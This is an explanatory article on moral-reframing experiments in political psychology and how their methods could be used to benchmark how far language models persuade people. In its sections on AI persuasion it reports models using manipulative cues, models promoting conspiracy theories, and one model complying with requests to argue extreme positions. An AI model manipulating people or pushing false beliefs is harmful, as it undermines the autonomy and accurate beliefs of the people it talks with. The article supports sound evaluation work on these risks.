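# Moral-Reframing Experiments as a Model for Benchmarking the Persuasiveness of Language Models

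## Moral reframing, framing effects and the measurement of AI persuasion

Two short opinion articles argue that the United States should keep its military spending high. The first appeals to fairness, arguing that the military lets people from poor families escape poverty and reach an equal standing with everyone else. The second appeals to loyalty and authority, arguing that the military unites the country and keeps it the greatest nation in the world. American conservatives tend to support high military spending already, usually for reasons like those in the second article. Liberals tend to oppose it, and the first article offers them a reason that fits their values.

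Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of values held by an audience that usually opposes it. Political psychologists test it by randomly assigning people to read one of two articles and then asking everyone the same questions. In one such experiment, on military spending, liberals who read an article arguing for the spending in terms of fairness supported it more than liberals who read the other article. The same procedure can measure how far a chatbot changes people's minds, and AI developers and government researchers now run such experiments on the language models behind chatbots.

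### Moral foundations

The idea behind the two articles comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed with several colleagues from the early 2000s. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong mostly by quick intuition, and their intuitions fall into five kinds of concern, called foundations. Care is about suffering and protection from harm, and fairness is about equal treatment and reciprocity. Loyalty is about the group, authority is about respect for leaders and tradition, and purity is about keeping the body and sacred things from contamination. Care and fairness are called the individualising foundations because they protect individual people, and the other three are called the binding foundations because they hold groups together.

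In surveys of thousands of people, liberals on average endorsed the individualising foundations more strongly than conservatives did, and conservatives endorsed the binding ones more strongly. But plenty of liberals are patriotic, and conservatives care about suffering too, so an experimenter who sorts people by ideology is using it as a rough stand-in for their values. A message is matched if its moral frame fits the recipient's values and mismatched otherwise. Because ideology is only a rough stand-in, some people in the "matched" group will have read an argument that does not fit their values.

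Matching an argument to its readers' moral values should help because people often experience their moral convictions as plain facts, which makes those convictions hard to shift. A reframed argument is meant to connect the policy to these convictions without changing them. Advocates rarely reframe their arguments unprompted. They mostly write in their own moral terms, even when they know that their readers are on the other side.

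### Two kinds of framing

Moral reframing is one case of a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by how an issue is presented. Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things, and what an experiment can show depends on which one it tests.

Equivalence framing presents the same facts as either gains or losses. The best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of participants chose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Another group faced the same choice, but was told that "400 people will die" under the certain programme. Although the options were identical, 72% of the first group chose the certain programme, compared with only 22% of the second.

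The general size of such effects is less clear than the famous case suggests. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the groups differed on average by 0.50 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average). The estimate fell to 0.22 when the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results more readily than dull ones.

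Emphasis framing stresses different considerations about the same issue. A newspaper can cover a planned wind farm as a story about jobs or about a spoiled view. The two stories contain different information, so a reader can like the project after one and dislike it after the other without making a logical mistake. Moral reframing is a form of emphasis framing, because the fairness article contains claims about poverty and opportunity that are absent from the loyalty article.

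The two military articles differ in nearly every way, including their examples and perhaps the quality of the writing, whereas the versions of the disease problem differ only in wording. If the fairness article persuades more liberals, the moral frame may be the reason, or it may just be the better article.

### Reading an experiment

Random assignment means choosing by chance, usually with a computer's random number, which article each participant reads. With enough participants, the groups will then differ only slightly, and by chance, in age, politics and everything else. If their attitudes afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the articles caused the difference. A control group reads nothing relevant to the issue. The average treatment effect is the mean attitude of the people who received a message minus that of the control group.

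Suppose an experimenter gives the two articles to liberals and conservatives, then measures their support for high military spending on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

| | Fairness article | Loyalty and authority article |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 48 | 40 |
| Conservatives | 66 | 68 |

Liberals score 8 points higher after the fairness article than after the other one, while conservatives score 2 points lower. An interaction is the difference between these two differences, here 8 − (−2) = 10 points. In a moral-reframing experiment, this is the matching effect, the extra persuasion that comes from a frame fitting its reader. The interaction also helps distinguish matching from writing quality, because an article that was simply better written should raise support among liberals and conservatives by similar amounts, leaving an interaction close to zero.

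The 8-point difference among liberals in the table compares the two articles with each other, since everybody read one or the other. Measuring how much each article persuaded people requires a control group. If liberals in that group averaged 41 and conservatives 65, the fairness article would have moved liberals up by 7 points and conservatives up by 1. With equal numbers of each, its average treatment effect would be 4 points. The loyalty article would have moved liberals down by 1 point and conservatives up by 3, for an average effect of 1 point. If liberals in the control group had instead averaged 47, the fairness article would have moved liberals up by only 1 point, and the loyalty article would have moved them down by 7. The matching effect would be 10 points in both cases because it doesn't depend on the control group.

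The average treatment effect measures how persuasive a message or a model is, while the interaction measures only whether fitting the message to the audience adds anything. The interaction also calls for some caution, because researchers can randomly assign articles but not ideology. Liberals and conservatives differ in age, religion and much else besides their moral values, and any of these differences could explain why they respond differently.

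### What counts as persuasion

For the purpose of measurement, persuasion means attitude change, which is the difference a message or conversation makes to the views people report, compared with a control group. This definition deliberately leaves out how the change came about and whether it was for the better.

Many people who worry about persuasive AI are really worried about manipulation, but they disagree about how the two are related. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat persuasion as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. They count manipulation as the kind of persuasion that bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, treats manipulation as separate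 from persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

An attitude score cannot show whether participants responded to sound reasons, to manipulative cues or to both. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and count the manipulative cues in the transcripts separately. The number of cues did not consistently predict how much participants were persuaded.

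Moral reframing can blur the border between legitimate persuasion and manipulation. The fairness case for military spending rests on claims that a reader can check. Psychologists have also reframed universal health care in terms of purity, using an article about unclean, infected and diseased Americans, which looks much more like playing on disgust. A questionnaire about health policy would record the same change of mind whether evidence or disgust had produced it.

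Attitude change also doesn't indicate whether an argument is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise average belief as well as lower it.

The same experiments show why researchers should not substitute ratings of an argument for measurements of attitude change. Participants found the model more informative and more collaborative when it was promoting the conspiracy, but large changes of belief were more common among those who had talked to the debunking model. How convincing people find an argument can therefore differ from how much it changes their minds.

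Two other measurements go by similar names. One measures a model's willingness to try to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions and recorded whether they complied. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never did on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The test did not measure whether anyone's attitude changed. Willingness can also distort a measurement of ability, because a model that refuses to argue will persuade nobody, even if it could have argued persuasively.

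The other is how easily a model can itself be persuaded. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, includes a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. The standard version of Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4% of cases.

### Why developers and governments want a number

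Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations and found that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and championship debaters did. Several researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute helped to write the paper. The ability to persuade this well could help people to give up smoking, but it could also serve fraudsters, or politicians who want to steer how people vote. Simon, who lists both good and harmful uses, thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit the effect in practice, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the experimental results have carried over outside the laboratory. They may be right, but a score that researchers could track from one model to the next would still show whether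 the ability is growing before anyone uses it on a large scale.

The law also creates a need for evidence. The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. As Akbulut and colleagues note, this defines the offence mainly by its outcome, so a regulator needs to know how a model affects people as well as what it writes. Because an ethical experiment cannot significantly harm its participants, researchers have to measure small, harmless changes and extrapolate from them.

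Among developers, Google has gone furthest towards making persuasion part of its release decisions. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September of that year. The framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for deciding when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google labels the level exploratory. The definition contains no figure, so someone still has to decide how many points of change on a scale count as "substantially".

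Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested a model against this level. Of the 610 people it recruited in the UK, 421 talked with a chatbot instructed to win them over to a set position and allowed to use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google recorded everyone's opinion before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. It then calculated an odds ratio by dividing the odds of a change among those who chatted by the odds among those who read the cards.

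The chatbot beat the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not do significantly better, and Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. With groups of this size, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Akbulut and colleagues later extended the method to nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again includes a chapter on harmful manipulation, with a capability assessment and a section on external testing.

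xAI did something much cheaper. Its system card for Grok 4.20 reports a game in which the model tries to make another AI model say a codeword, and no human being takes part. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, against 13% for the earlier Grok 4. From this xAI inferred that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The inference is weak, since a model might be bad at slipping codewords into a conversation and very good at arguing about taxes.

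### From a single study to a benchmark

An odds ratio against flashcards cannot be directly compared with a share of codeword games won, and neither can be converted into points of attitude change against a control group that read nothing relevant. Each may be a sensible measure, but they cannot be used to determine whether Google's model is more persuasive than xAI's, or by how much.

A benchmark is a standard test that different people can run on different models to get comparable scores. A psychologist testing moral reframing in a single study can choose any issue and write two good articles, but a benchmark has to fix the issues, the wording of the questions, the instructions to the model, the length of the conversation and the kind of person who takes part. Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed between their three domains and between countries, so the score of a model tested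 on British voters and tax policy cannot be compared with that of one tested on Indian investors. According to King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google has published everything that other groups need to run its studies, which removes one obstacle.

Holding the materials constant is harder with a chatbot than with an article. In the military-spending experiment, the two texts are the treatment, and anyone can read them and give them to a new sample. When a model writes its own replies, each participant gets a different text, so the researcher can hold constant only the conditions under which the model produces it.

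The test also has to be repeatable for every new model, and developers release several a year. Each run needs new participants, because earlier ones have already argued about the issue. It also needs a new control group. If a war broke out between two runs, support for military spending might rise by more than any chatbot could raise it, and a score based on last year's control group would include the war's effect as part of the new model's.

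## How a moral-reframing experiment works

The military-spending experiment followed an earlier one on the environment. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) had coders rate 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces for each of the five moral foundations. Care, which liberals endorse more strongly than conservatives do, was rated highest in both. Feinberg and Willer then wrote an article that argued for protecting the environment in terms of filth and contamination. They randomly assigned 308 Americans to read that article, a more conventional one about harm to nature, or a history of the necktie. Conservatives who read about contamination were more concerned about the environment than conservatives who read either of the other texts. Liberals' answers differed little across the three texts.

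In 2015 the same two psychologists published six studies on other issues. Two looked at the arguments people write to persuade the other side. In the other four, people read articles on universal health care, military spending, same-sex marriage and making English the official language of the United States.

### Writing the articles

In three of the four reading experiments, the psychologists wrote two articles in favour of the same policy. They modelled both on newspaper opinion pieces and kept them to a similar length, about 260 to 350 words depending on the issue. If one article had been twice as long, its readers might have changed their minds because they had more argument to read.

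The researchers framed each article using words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists words that psychologists associate with each foundation. The fairness article on health care used words like "unfair" and "unjust", and the purity article used "unclean" and "disgusting". A pilot test confirmed that each article came across as an argument from the intended foundation.

The pilot test matters most when an experiment finds no effect. If an article meant to appeal to loyalty doesn't persuade conservatives, the theory may be wrong, or the article may have had little to do with loyalty. The review *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) suggests several ways a reframed message can fail: the frame can be too weak, the link between policy and value can be unconvincing, or other arguments can overshadow the moral one. The names of the foundations are also rather broad. Fairness,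 for example, can mean equality or people getting what they have earned. In one experiment on charity appeals described in the review, equality worked better on liberals and earned reward worked better on conservatives.

Two articles can pass a pilot test of their frames and still not be equally good. In the environment experiment, the contamination article had a picture of a person drinking dirty water, while the harm article had pictures of tree stumps and a dead coral reef. In *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) kept more of the message constant. They described a fictional presidential candidate with either moderately or highly progressive economic policies, and they paired each set of policies with different reasons for supporting it. One version of the candidate talked about equality and social justice, another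 about patriotism and tradition, and a third only about growth and jobs. The researchers also checked the frame on the people whose attitudes they were measuring, by asking them how conservative the candidate's values seemed.

### Measuring the readers

Before reading anything, participants in the 2015 experiments rated themselves on social policy and on economic policy, from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The psychologists averaged the two ratings. They collected the ratings first because an article about patriotism might affect how conservative a person feels.

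After reading, participants rated their agreement with several statements about the policy, such as "Cutting funding to the military would be a mistake", from 1 to 5. The psychologists averaged these answers too. The answer to a single statement also depends on things unrelated to the policy, such as a dislike of the wording, and averaging over several statements partly cancels these out. Cronbach's alpha, which usually lies between 0 and 1, indicates how closely the answers to a set of statements correlate. It was 0.91 for the three statements on military spending.

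The participants were volunteers from the classified-ad site Craigslist, university alumni, and paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They leaned liberal, with averages of 3.2 to 3.5 on the seven-point scale.

In the health-care experiment, the psychologists dropped 30 of 288 people because they had spent less than 20 seconds on the article, too little time to read it. Excluding them is reasonable, but if the article about diseased Americans put off more readers than the one about rights, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable, even though people had been assigned to them at random.

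### The regression

An experimenter could split the participants into liberals and conservatives and compare averages, as in the invented table in the previous section. But that treats somebody who answers 3 the same as somebody who answers 1. A regression with an interaction term uses the whole scale:

support = b₀ + b₁ × frame + b₂ × ideology + b₃ × (frame × ideology) + error

For military spending, let frame be +½ for people who read the fairness article and −½ for people who read the loyalty and authority article. Let ideology be a person's score minus the sample average of 3.20, so that zero stands for the average participant. The coefficients then have these meanings:

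- b₀ is the average participant's predicted support, averaged over the two articles.
- b₁ is the gap between the two articles for the average participant. The estimate was 0.25 points in favour of the fairness article.
- b₂ is the rise in support with each step towards the conservative end of the scale. It was 0.34.
- b₃ is the change in the gap between the articles with each such step. It was −0.21, so the fairness article lost its advantage as readers became more conservative. This is the matching effect.

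The error term covers everything else that makes one person's answer differ from another's.

A significant b₃ shows that the gap depends on ideology, but not which participants were persuaded. To find out, the psychologists calculated simple slopes, the gaps that the equation predicts at particular ideology scores. They chose the scores one standard deviation (1.32 points) below the average (liberal) and above it (conservative). At the liberal score the gap is 0.25 + 0.21 × 1.32, or about half a point on the five-point scale. At the conservative score it is 0.25 − 0.21 × 1.32, which is close to zero. The published estimates, calculated from unrounded coefficients, are 0.52 and −0.02.

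In a sample that leans liberal, it can be misleading to label people "conservative" because they score one standard deviation above the average. That score is 4.52 on a scale where 4 means moderate, and it was only 4.38 in the environment experiment. The main results for "conservatives" therefore describe people slightly to the right of centre, and a straight line may fit strong conservatives badly. Voelkel and colleagues instead calculated the gaps at fixed points on the ideology scale. Fixed points suit a benchmark better because the meaning of "conservative" would otherwise change with each sample.

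The table gives results for the group each reframed article was meant to persuade. All differences are on five-point scales. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Policy | People analysed | Articles compared | Target group | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | 258 | Purity vs fairness | Conservatives | 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
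| Universal health care | 258 | Purity vs fairness | Conservatives | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.54 |
| Military spending | 306 | Fairness vs loyalty and authority | Liberals | 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Loyalty vs fairness | Conservatives | 0.58 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Loyalty vs history of skiing | Conservatives | 0.52 | 0.02 to 1.02 |
| Official English | 278 | Fairness vs history of neckties | Liberals | 0.42 | 0.07 to 0.77 |

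Every difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the intervals come close to zero and one includes it. Samples of around 300 or fewer are small for estimating an interaction.

In the experiment on official English, the interaction with ideology narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.05). The psychologists had also given participants a 30-item questionnaire on the moral foundations, which directly measured how much each person cared about fairness. When they used this measure in place of ideology, the interaction was clearly significant. The article raised support by 0.48 points among people who cared a lot about fairness and had no significant effect among those who cared little.

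This is better evidence for matching than a result based on ideology, but the experiment tested only one argument for official English, against the necktie article. The people who cared most about fairness had also been the least favourable to the policy, so they may have moved further because they had more room to move. An article about national unity might have moved them just as much.

### Why some participants read about skiing

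Conservatives who read the loyalty article on same-sex marriage, which described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans, scored 0.58 points higher than conservatives who read the fairness article. As with the invented figures for military spending, we can't tell from that gap alone whether the loyalty article raised support or the fairness article lowered it. The difference matters to an advocate, who would do best to say nothing if the loyalty article had no effect.

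This is why the psychologists gave a third group a placebo, an article on the history of skiing that had the same form as the treatment but argued nothing relevant. Conservatives who read it scored only 0.07 apart from those who read the fairness article, but 0.52 lower than those who read the loyalty article. So nearly all of the gap between the loyalty and fairness groups came from the loyalty article raising support, although with an interval from 0.02 to 1.02, the true gain could be anything from negligible to very large.

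In the environment experiment, conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.60 higher than those who read about harm, but only 0.39 higher than those who read about neckties. The other 0.21 is how far the harm readers scored below the necktie readers. Feinberg and Willer treat the harm article as having had no effect, and that difference may well be due to chance. Still, comparing only the two environmental articles would have overstated the contamination article's effect by about half.

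Comparison with the skiing group also gives the loyalty article's overall effect. For a participant of average ideology, the loyalty article raised support for same-sex marriage by only 0.16 points more than the skiing article, a difference that was not significant. The article therefore had little average treatment effect, even though it succeeded as a matched message. One reason is that liberals already averaged 4.54 out of 5 and had little room to move up. According to the review by Feinberg and Willer, most reframing studies find no effect on people who already agree. A benchmark should avoid issues on which half the sample starts at the top of the scale, since even an excellent argument would score badly there.

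### Two candidates in 2016

Without a placebo group, even a large difference can be hard to interpret. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2017) reports a test of messages against Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton about ten weeks before the 2016 presidential election. A loyalty message accused Trump of disloyal acts such as dodging the draft during the Vietnam War, and a fairness message accused him of discriminating against Muslims. Conservatives' average stated likelihood of voting for Trump was 56 out of 100 after the loyalty message and 75 after the fairness message.

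A 19-point difference is very large for a paragraph of campaign text, but it comes from only 85 conservatives. No participants read a neutral message, so the loyalty message may have lowered support for Trump, or the message about Muslims may have raised it. Voelkel and Feinberg acknowledge that they cannot tell which happened, but they lean towards the first explanation because earlier experiments with control groups had supported it.

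They also asked about ideology after the message rather than before. Reading an attack on Trump might have led a few wavering conservatives to call themselves moderates. If one message did this more than the other, the two groups would differ in the kinds of people counted as conservatives.

The Clinton experiment, with 392 participants, produced weaker results. The fairness message, about her paid speeches to Wall Street banks, should have worked best on liberals. Liberals who read it were 13 points less likely to say they would vote for her than liberals who read a message about loyalty. They also felt colder towards her, but were just as willing to accept her as president. None of the three interactions was significant at the usual threshold, with p-values of 0.09 for warmth, 0.16 for acceptance and 0.28 for voting.

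On voting, the 13-point difference among liberals was significant and the difference among conservatives was almost exactly zero, but this doesn't show that the frame affected the two groups differently. There were only 76 conservatives, and their confidence interval ran from about −16 to +16, so the data were also compatible with a 13-point drop among them. The interaction tests whether the groups differ, and here it gave no good reason to think that they did. With language models, it is similarly easy to conclude by mistake that one model is more persuasive than another because its effect is significant and the other's is not.

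### Does moral fit explain the effect?

The theory is that reframed arguments work because they fit the reader's values. To test this, the psychologists asked participants in the same-sex marriage experiment to rate from 1 to 5 how much the article's message resonated with their values. They then ran a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not.

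First, they estimated how much the frame changed reported fit. Conservatives rated the loyalty article 0.48 points higher on fit than the fairness article. Then they estimated how strongly fit predicted support for same-sex marriage among people who had read the same article. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the frame's effect on support that passes through fit. To get a confidence interval, they repeated the calculation on thousands of random resamples of their data. The interval for the loyalty article compared with the fairness article was 0.11 to 0.55, which excludes zero.

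The first of these steps is an experimental result, because readers were randomly assigned to articles. The second is only a correlation, since nobody was randomly assigned to feel that an article fitted their values. A reader who came to support same-sex marriage for some other reason, such as finding the couples in the article likeable, might afterwards report that the message resonated. Warmer feelings towards gay people could also raise both reported fit and support for same-sex marriage. In either case, the analysis would show an indirect effect even if fit had not persuaded anyone.

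The military-spending experiment has a similar weakness. Its mediator was agreement with statements that were nearly the same as the fairness article's claim, such as that the military helps reduce inequality. Liberals who read the article agreed more with its claim and also supported the spending more. That is consistent with the theory, but most persuasive arguments would produce the same pattern.

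The same kind of test has supported several rival explanations. In the environment experiment, disgust partly mediated the effect of the contamination article. The review by Feinberg and Willer also describes a study in which the mediator was how clear and relatable the message seemed, and another in which conservatives were persuaded largely because they thought the writer was a fellow conservative. These explanations may all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about chatbots, since a reader who knows that a machine wrote the text has less reason to see its author as a fellow conservative.

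Voelkel and colleagues say that their own mediation analysis offers only correlational evidence. To get stronger evidence, an experimenter would have to change fit while keeping the message the same, perhaps by randomly assigning some readers to an exercise that makes them care more about fairness before everyone reads the same article.

### The arguments people write unprompted

The psychologists looked at whether people reframe without being told to in two writing studies in 2015. They asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write four or five sentences that would convince conservatives who opposed it. Those who succeeded would enter a draw for $50. Four research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis then judged which values each argument appealed to, and they could choose more than one.

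Only 9% of the liberals appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74% appealed to care or fairness. A third contradicted conservative values, for instance by telling religious readers that their faith should play no part in the law. In the other study, 84 conservatives argued to liberals for making English the official language, and 8% appealed to liberal values.

When the psychologists showed people both versions of an argument, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives recognised the reframed one as the better choice. So part of the difficulty seems to be thinking of a reframed argument in the first place. Some people are also reluctant to use one. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla surveyed 249 American liberals and found that those who opposed the technique did so out of concern for their integrity.

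Researchers can measure the same thing in a language model without any participants. They would ask the model to persuade a conservative, without mentioning values in the instructions, and count how many of its arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. The human figures of 8% and 9% are a rough point of comparison, though only for two issues. The count would also help explain differences in persuasion scores, because a model whose arguments suit readers' values by default may score higher for that reason alone.

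Counting moral words is an easy way to measure how much a text draws on each moral foundation. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had three older models write 134,136 attacks on press releases from American agencies, mostly in defence, using 23 named persuasive techniques. They then calculated what share of the moral words in each text belonged to each foundation. In GPT-4's texts, care had the largest average share (0.32) and purity the smallest (0.04).

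Some of Kao and colleagues' results suggest that word counts can misidentify the moral value a text appeals to. When GPT-4 wrote in the style called flag waving, which should be the purest appeal to loyalty, care scored 0.38 and loyalty only 0.23. Texts about defence agencies probably contain many words about protection and safety whatever they argue. Kao and colleagues also counted only words for virtues. The purity article on health care persuaded readers with words for impurity, such as "unclean", which their method would have missed.

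Human judges can follow the argument rather than the vocabulary, but they don't always agree. The judges of the same-sex marriage arguments agreed moderately, with an alpha of 0.70. Five judges rated liberals' arguments against Trump on a separate five-point scale for each foundation, and their alpha for authority was 0.11, close to no agreement. A simple question, such as whether an argument appeals to any conservative value, seems to work better than five fine-grained ratings.

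### What carries over to model-written messages

The design works with few changes when a model writes the text. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, used it in three experiments with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated a policy, read either a message written by OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing, and then rated the policy again. The messages raised support by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These experiments measured persuasion in general and did not vary the moral frame, but a researcher who wanted to vary it could take over the following parts directly:

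- random assignment, with a placebo article for the control group
- questions about ideology, and preferably about moral values too, before anyone reads a message
- an attitude score averaged over several statements
- a check of each message's frame by readers who do not know the hypothesis
- a regression with a frame-by-values interaction, and simple slopes at fixed points on the scale

Keeping the replies equal in length takes more work, because a model's output varies. The researcher can set a word limit in the instructions and compare the lengths afterwards.

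Checking the frame also takes more work when a language model writes the texts. A psychologist who uses two articles has to check only those two, but the result then depends on them. A model can write a new text for every reader. In the experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, each participant received a slightly different message with the same basic content, aim and tone, so that no single text could decide the result. With a thousand texts, the researcher has to check a random sample and report how many of those texts don't use the intended frame.

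## Whether moral reframing replicates

Most of the experiments in the previous section had around 300 participants or fewer, and the psychologists who ran them usually wrote the messages themselves. A benchmark can use the matching effect as a yardstick only if other researchers find an effect of roughly the same size in new samples. Several teams have looked for it, mostly with messages about the environment, the subject of Feinberg and Willer's 2013 experiment. Some found no matching effect, although very large experiments have shown that a moral message can persuade people.

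### Pre-registered replications

Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, pre-registered their test. They publicly recorded their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, so nobody could suspect them of choosing an analysis to suit the results. They wrote three pro-environmental messages, each based on one binding foundation. One asked people to protect the environment "as a sign of loyalty to our country", another appealed to respect for authority, and the third was about keeping nature pure. In a pilot study, 96 people tried to pick the foundation behind each message from six descriptions. Between 64% and 70% picked the intended one, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

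In the main experiment, 705 Americans read one of these three messages or a control message made up of the sentences the three had in common. The control group therefore also read an appeal to protect the environment, but without the moral language. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to do each of ten things, such as composting and reusing grocery bags.

Among people who read the control message, ratings fell by 0.15 points with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale, so a moral message would need an interaction with ideology of +0.15 to close the gap completely. The estimates were as follows.

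| Message | Interaction with conservatism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Authority | −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.05 |
| Purity | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.08 |

Two of the three estimates are in the wrong direction. The intervals are consistent with the purity message closing up to about half of the gap and the loyalty message nearly all of it. The moral messages also did no better on average. For a participant of average ideology, the regression predicts a difference of less than a tenth of a point between each moral message and the plain one. There was no interaction in whether participants asked for more information about protecting the environment.

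This may have been a hard test for moral reframing. The messages differed from the control by only a phrase or two, while the 2015 articles were about 300 words long. Kim and colleagues point out that the control message mentioned "the places we live in", which some readers may have taken as an appeal to loyalty. They also had no message about care or fairness, so they could not check whether the binding messages would have worked better than one. In the 2013 experiment, the contamination article had a larger advantage over the article about harm than over the control article, a history of the necktie.

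Another possible explanation is that a single binding foundation isn't enough. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko et al., 2016) combined all three binding foundations in one message, which told readers to take pride in an American tradition of civic duty. Liberals and conservatives differed less in their climate attitudes, conservation intentions and donations after reading this message than after reading one about reducing harm. If this explanation is right, a repeat of that experiment should succeed.

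Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tried to replicate Wolsko and colleagues' work in two pre-registered studies and did not find the effect. In both studies, an appeal to conservative values failed to bring liberals and conservatives closer together in their attitudes or intentions. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier, unpublished pre-registered attempt by Crawford in 2018, which also failed.

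Other results were more favorable. In 2021, Çavdar found the purity result again in a Turkish sample. In 2020, Hurst and Stern raised conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels with a message that drew on every moral foundation, although they found little change in what people intended to do or wanted to learn. These successes and failures could come from an effect that depends heavily on the text and the audience, or from an effect near zero that some experiments overestimate by chance.

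Kim and colleagues recruited from one online marketplace and ran their experiment once, yet they excluded 109 of the 903 people who completed the survey (12%) because those people said they were already familiar with the study. This is a concern for benchmarks, because a test that recruits from the same marketplace for every new model will draw more and more people who know what it is about.

### Two megastudies

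A megastudy tests many messages at once, on the same outcomes and with participants from the same pool, so the messages can be compared more directly than if they were tested in separate experiments. Two megastudies of climate messages appeared in early 2026.

Jan Voelkel, who had earlier tested the fictional presidential candidates, led the first. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) began with five replication studies of three well-known strategies. The replications, with 3,216 participants, found only limited evidence that any of the three persuaded people. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes each, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

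The messages worked about equally well on both parties. Voelkel and colleagues note that this conflicts with theories that predict a targeted message will work better on its target. A poor understanding of moral reframing is unlikely to explain the result, since Feinberg, Willer and Wolsko all co-wrote the paper. According to Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, the message that most increased people's belief that the world has warmed simply told them that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.

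Moral reframing did much better in the second megastudy. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) invited other researchers and practitioners to submit ideas for getting people to act on climate change, and tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. Feinberg, Willer and Kylie Fuller submitted one of them. It described America's natural wonders as pure and sacred places that pollution and warming were tainting, and had participants write about whether such places should be kept pure. A control group of 1,739 people received no intervention.

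The purity appeal raised financial advocacy by 6 percentage points, more than any other intervention. This measure combined donations to environmental organisations with a commitment to leave banks that fund fossil fuels. The appeal came second on public advocacy, such as joining a climate march, and on political advocacy, such as signing a petition. On both measures, its effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of the top intervention, a message that collective action works and feels good. Most of the other interventions had little effect on Republicans, but the purity appeal raised their financial advocacy by 7 points (interval 2 to 11).

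Goldwert and colleagues tested 17 interventions on four groups of outcomes, and a few of these 68 comparisons would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, all the purity appeal's effects remained significant except a small one on personal commitments, such as eating less beef. The other effects also remained when they accounted for differences in dropout between groups.

An appeal to patriotism, which presented protecting the environment as a way to preserve the American way of life, increased one outcome that took effort: writing a letter to a political representative. It raised the odds of writing one by 27%, which corresponds to an increase from 41% of people in the control group to about 47%. The researchers delivered the letters, and the result was almost the same when they counted only those in favour of climate action.

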